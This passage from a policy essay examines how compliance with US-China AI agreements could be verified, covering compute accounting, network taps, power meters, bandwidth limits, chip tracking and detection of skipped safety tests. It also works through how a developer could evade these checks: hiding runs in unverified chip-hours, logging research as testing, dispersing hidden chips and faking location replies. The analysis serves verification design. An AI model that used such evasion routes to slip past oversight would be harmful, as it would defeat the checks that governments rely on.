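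Even if the developer also defeated the tap, the power meters might still reveal undeclared computing. For example, if the declared jobs should use about 30 percent of the data centre's capacity but the meters show it running at 90 percent, checkers would ask what the rest of the chips were doing. They could also rerun a sample of the declared jobs on chips they had physically secured, to see whether the results and the compute used matched the declaration.

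The other three layers depend on the people who run the data centre. An engineer might report the secret training run, contradict a colleague in an interview, or mention the run in a message that a foreign intelligence agency reads. Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how well any of the three would work, since accomplices may be loyal and good at lying. Scher and Thiergart are more confident about whistleblowers and interviews. They also suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help violate international agreements. This could matter in a laboratory where AI does much of the work and few humans know about each project. They thought that building such refusals into the models of 2024 would probably be feasible after a few years of research.

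How much several layers help depends on whether they fail independently. If each of six independent layers misses 40 percent of violations, about 0.4 percent (0.4^6) get past all six. Baker and colleagues want each layer to do every part of the task in its own way, including finding hidden data centres. But if a cheaper system had devices only at declared sites, the first three layers would all miss a hidden data centre. The other three would all miss it 6.4 percent of the time (0.4^3), and more often if only the same few loyal engineers knew about it.

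### Accounting for every chip-hour

Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting for a single data centre in roughly these steps:

1. The developer keeps a register of what its chips do.
2. Checkers verify the register, for instance by repeating some of the jobs.
3. They subtract the verified jobs from the total number of chip-hours available.
4. If too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run, the developer has shown that this data centre did not carry one out.

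An illustrative data centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so one chip-hour is 1.44 × 10^18 operations. A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations needs about 347 million chip-hours, or every chip in the building working for 145 days. If checkers can verify 97 percent of the chip-hours in that period, about 10 million remain unverified. A second run of that size could not have been hidden in them, because they are only 3 percent of what it would need.

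This reasoning treats all of a country's computing power the way the nuclear agency treats a country's uranium. It fails if the count leaves out a data centre. The remaining 3 percent is also more than enough to remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning.

Checkers can sometimes avoid reading the register at all. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips, for example 128 of them, so that the group can answer customers but cannot take part in a larger training run. Suppose the link carries one megabyte a second, which is ample for text. Sending a full update for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take

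2 × 10^12 bytes / 10^6 bytes per second = 2 × 10^6 seconds

That is about 23 days for a single update, and training needs many thousands of them. Better compression would shorten that time, and methods for training across distant sites keep improving. Still, a suspicious government might find the limit easier to accept because inspectors could enforce it with physical access and monitoring, without seeing the developer's code.

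### Why a skipped test hardly shows

Safety tests are tiny by comparison. For each token it processes, a model does roughly two operations per active parameter, meaning each weight it uses for that token. Suppose testers run 10 billion tokens, enough for a million answers of 10,000 tokens each, through a model with 200 billion active parameters. The compute is

2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 4 × 10^21 operations

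This is 0.0008 percent of the training run above, or about 2,800 chip-hours, which the whole data centre could complete in about 100 seconds. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the tests might take several minutes. The 10 million chip-hours that the checkers could not verify are still thousands of times larger.

A developer could therefore cancel all of these tests without visibly changing its total compute. Random samples of the register would not help much either, because checkers would usually find no testing even if every test had taken place. If they drew 10,000 equal slices of the data centre's compute at random, the chance that at least one came from testing would be about 8 percent.

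Large-scale use of a model is much easier to detect. If 50 million customers each used 20,000 tokens a day, the service would need about 11,600 of the 100,000 chips, or nearly 12 percent. A developer that released a model to the public before its declared tests were over could not hide this use within an unverified 3 percent. Internal use could still go unnoticed, as it could in Dean and Larsen's database of jobs, because 10,000 copies of the model, each producing 50 tokens a second, would need only about 500 chips, or 2,500 at a fifth of the efficiency assumed here.

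To check the tests themselves, inspectors would have to ask the developer to identify the relevant records instead of looking at totals. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that could support this. Network taps would capture evidence as the chips ran, and the developer would commit to its records before anyone chose which ones to examine. The evidence could show which chips ran each pass through a model and when. For example, if the developer said it had tested its new model between 09:00 and 09:20 on 3 March, inspectors could examine random records from those twenty minutes. They would have good reason to be suspicious if the developer could not name a time.

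In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, lists claims it hopes to make checkable, including that the model on a given set of chips has passed certain evaluations. It warns that some tools can verify only one kind of claim. For example, a power meter built to detect secret training may be useless for checking biology tests. Amodo therefore wants companies and governments to say which claims they care about most.

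### Heavier tests with agents

Tests of AI agents narrow the gap in computing power between testing and training. Suppose a developer sets 500 long tasks and allows 20 attempts at each. A team of 50 agents makes each attempt, and each agent uses 20 million tokens. The tests would use 10^13 tokens, a thousand times as many as in the first example, and require 4 × 10^24 operations. That is 0.8 percent of the training compute and would occupy the whole data centre for about 28 hours.

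Checkers would be more likely to notice that the developer had skipped tests this large if they tallied chip-hours more often. Over the 145-day training run, the tests' 2.8 million chip-hours are well below the 10 million that go unverified. Over two weeks, the data centre has 33.6 million chip-hours in all, and the unverified 3 percent is only about 1 million. The tests should have used nearly three times that much, so skipping them would leave a visible gap if the chips stood idle.

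Anthropic's old rule called for spending 1 percent of compute on elicitation, which would have been just enough to check in this way. In the example, that is 3.5 million chip-hours, or a day and a half of the data centre's time. Running 5,000 questions about viruses would still use too little compute to detect.

A dishonest developer could keep the chips busy with ordinary research for 28 hours and record it in the register as testing, and the power meters would show no difference. Checkers would have to repeat some of the recorded tests to detect this. Tests that use more computing power also give the developer more reason to cheat. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, skipping the first set of tests saves about $5,600 and skipping the agent tests saves $5.6 million, and it also frees chips that the company may badly want for research.

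### Hidden chips

These calculations hold only if the checkers know about every chip. A developer could complete the example training run in a year on about 40,000 hidden chips. It might divide them among eight sites of 5,000 each, since developers are increasingly able to train one model across separate data centres.

Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory, count them again in each declared data centre, and install cameras to check that none are removed. Both governments could start these inspections immediately if they agreed to them.

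Newer chips might also report their location by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply takes 10 milliseconds to arrive after the server sends its signal, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Delaying the reply can make the chip appear further away, but not closer. Several servers around a region could narrow down the location without revealing the exact building. As with a signed test result, anyone who extracted the chip's private key could fake the reply.

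Export controls make chips easier to track by keeping most of them in a few countries, but this may not last. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, as China tries to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne. The United States could learn from Nvidia how many chips it had sold, but it would need inspectors in Chinese factories to count Chinese-made chips. Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries, which the American government is trying to restrict. A complete account would need those countries' cooperation too.

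A hidden group of 500 chips would be far harder to find than one of 40,000, and in the example it was enough to run 10,000 copies of an untested model. The developer would first have to get the weights out of the declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights in one place and closely monitoring the computers there. Developers already have a reason to do this because it also protects against theft.

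### Intelligence gathering and the fear of spies

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* divides ten methods into three groups by how much access they require. "National technical means" need little or no access, so a country can use them without permission. Inspections need the suspected country's approval, and the third group depends on rules for advanced chips. Intelligence agencies may learn when a data centre begins training a model, but learning whether testers did their work would take something like a stolen test log or a source in the testing team.

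Such evidence could be very good, but the government that held it might be unable to use it openly. If American intelligence had read a Chinese developer's messages about a cancelled test, publishing them would reveal how it got them. If it withheld them, China could call the accusation invented, and other countries would have no way to judge. Baker and colleagues list as drawbacks that this layer is more adversarial than the others and that outsiders find its results harder to verify.

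Access that lets inspectors check a test could also let spies steal a model. A network tap may intercept parts of the weights as they pass between chips. A chip register shows how much computing power a rival has and when it is about to finish its next model. An honest count of China's chips would also reveal how well American export controls are working. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over AI chips and those controls remains unsettled.

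Both governments entered the talks with new suspicions. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying the output of American models to train their own, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that, because of such rivalry, worries about intent, access and security could disrupt any discussion of AI safety between the two countries.

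Lawfare suggests that the two countries could check compliance with a treaty using privacy-preserving computation, which would protect their secrets much as an enclave does in a single test. For a whole data centre, the Oxford report describes a scheme that combines special-purpose verification hardware installed among the chips with a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust to do the private computations. The separate data centre moves the risk of tampering into one building, where it is easier to guard against, but each side would have to believe that the other had hidden nothing in the walls or wiring.

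Another concern is that a chip that reports what it is running might also accept an order to stop. Neither country would want its rival to be able to turn off its data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such order. It would probably be simpler to build devices that can only observe.

### What both sides might accept

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih and eleven other Chinese and Western authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. It sorts the options into three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. For a suspected cut in testing, oversight would naturally mean inspectors, auditors and interviews. Proof would mean evidence that a rival can check for itself, such as a signed result tied to the released model. Infrastructure would mean observing the chips and data centres,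 as the taps, meters and registers do.

The approaches complement each other because each requires something different from the country under inspection. An inspector can ask why a developer cancelled its biology tests, but the country has to let the inspector in. A signed result can be sent across a border without an inspector, but it depends on a chip that both countries trust. A power meter works even if the developer is dishonest and does not expose its secrets, but it cannot distinguish a biology test from ordinary customer use.

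Shih and colleagues write that the methods vary in maturity, and that working out practical arrangements will take more research, trials, and talks with officials and industry. They do not claim to have found a scheme that both governments would accept, but they discuss how the two countries might develop the tools in a way both trust. This is a modest place to begin but probably the right one, because China is unlikely to install American meters it had no part in designing, and the United States is at least as unlikely to install Chinese ones.

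Engineers from both countries could do joint research without secret models by building a small cluster, loading it with a model with public weights, and taking turns trying to cheat. One team might declare 10,000 test runs and carry out only 6,000, while the other tried to detect the shortfall from the taps, the meters and a sample of the records. Baker and colleagues want pilot programmes and deliberate attacks of this kind because many of the technologies have never been built or tried against an opponent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) likewise recommends starting with an incomplete system that has the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want more.

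China would need a reason to go further, and access to better chips might be one. Baker and colleagues point out that if the United States could verify how exported chips were used, it might not have to ban their sale to whole countries. American companies would sell more, and China would get better chips in exchange for letting inspectors see how they were used. Neither government seems interested now. Bessent has praised Trump's "very firm line" on chip exports, and China has placed only small orders, apparently because it would rather depend on its own suppliers.

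Private companies would also have to take part, since they run the tests and own most of the records. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage regardless of any alert system their governments set up. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could ask one developer from each country to file the dates of its next round of tests in advance, which would reveal no secrets and need no new hardware.
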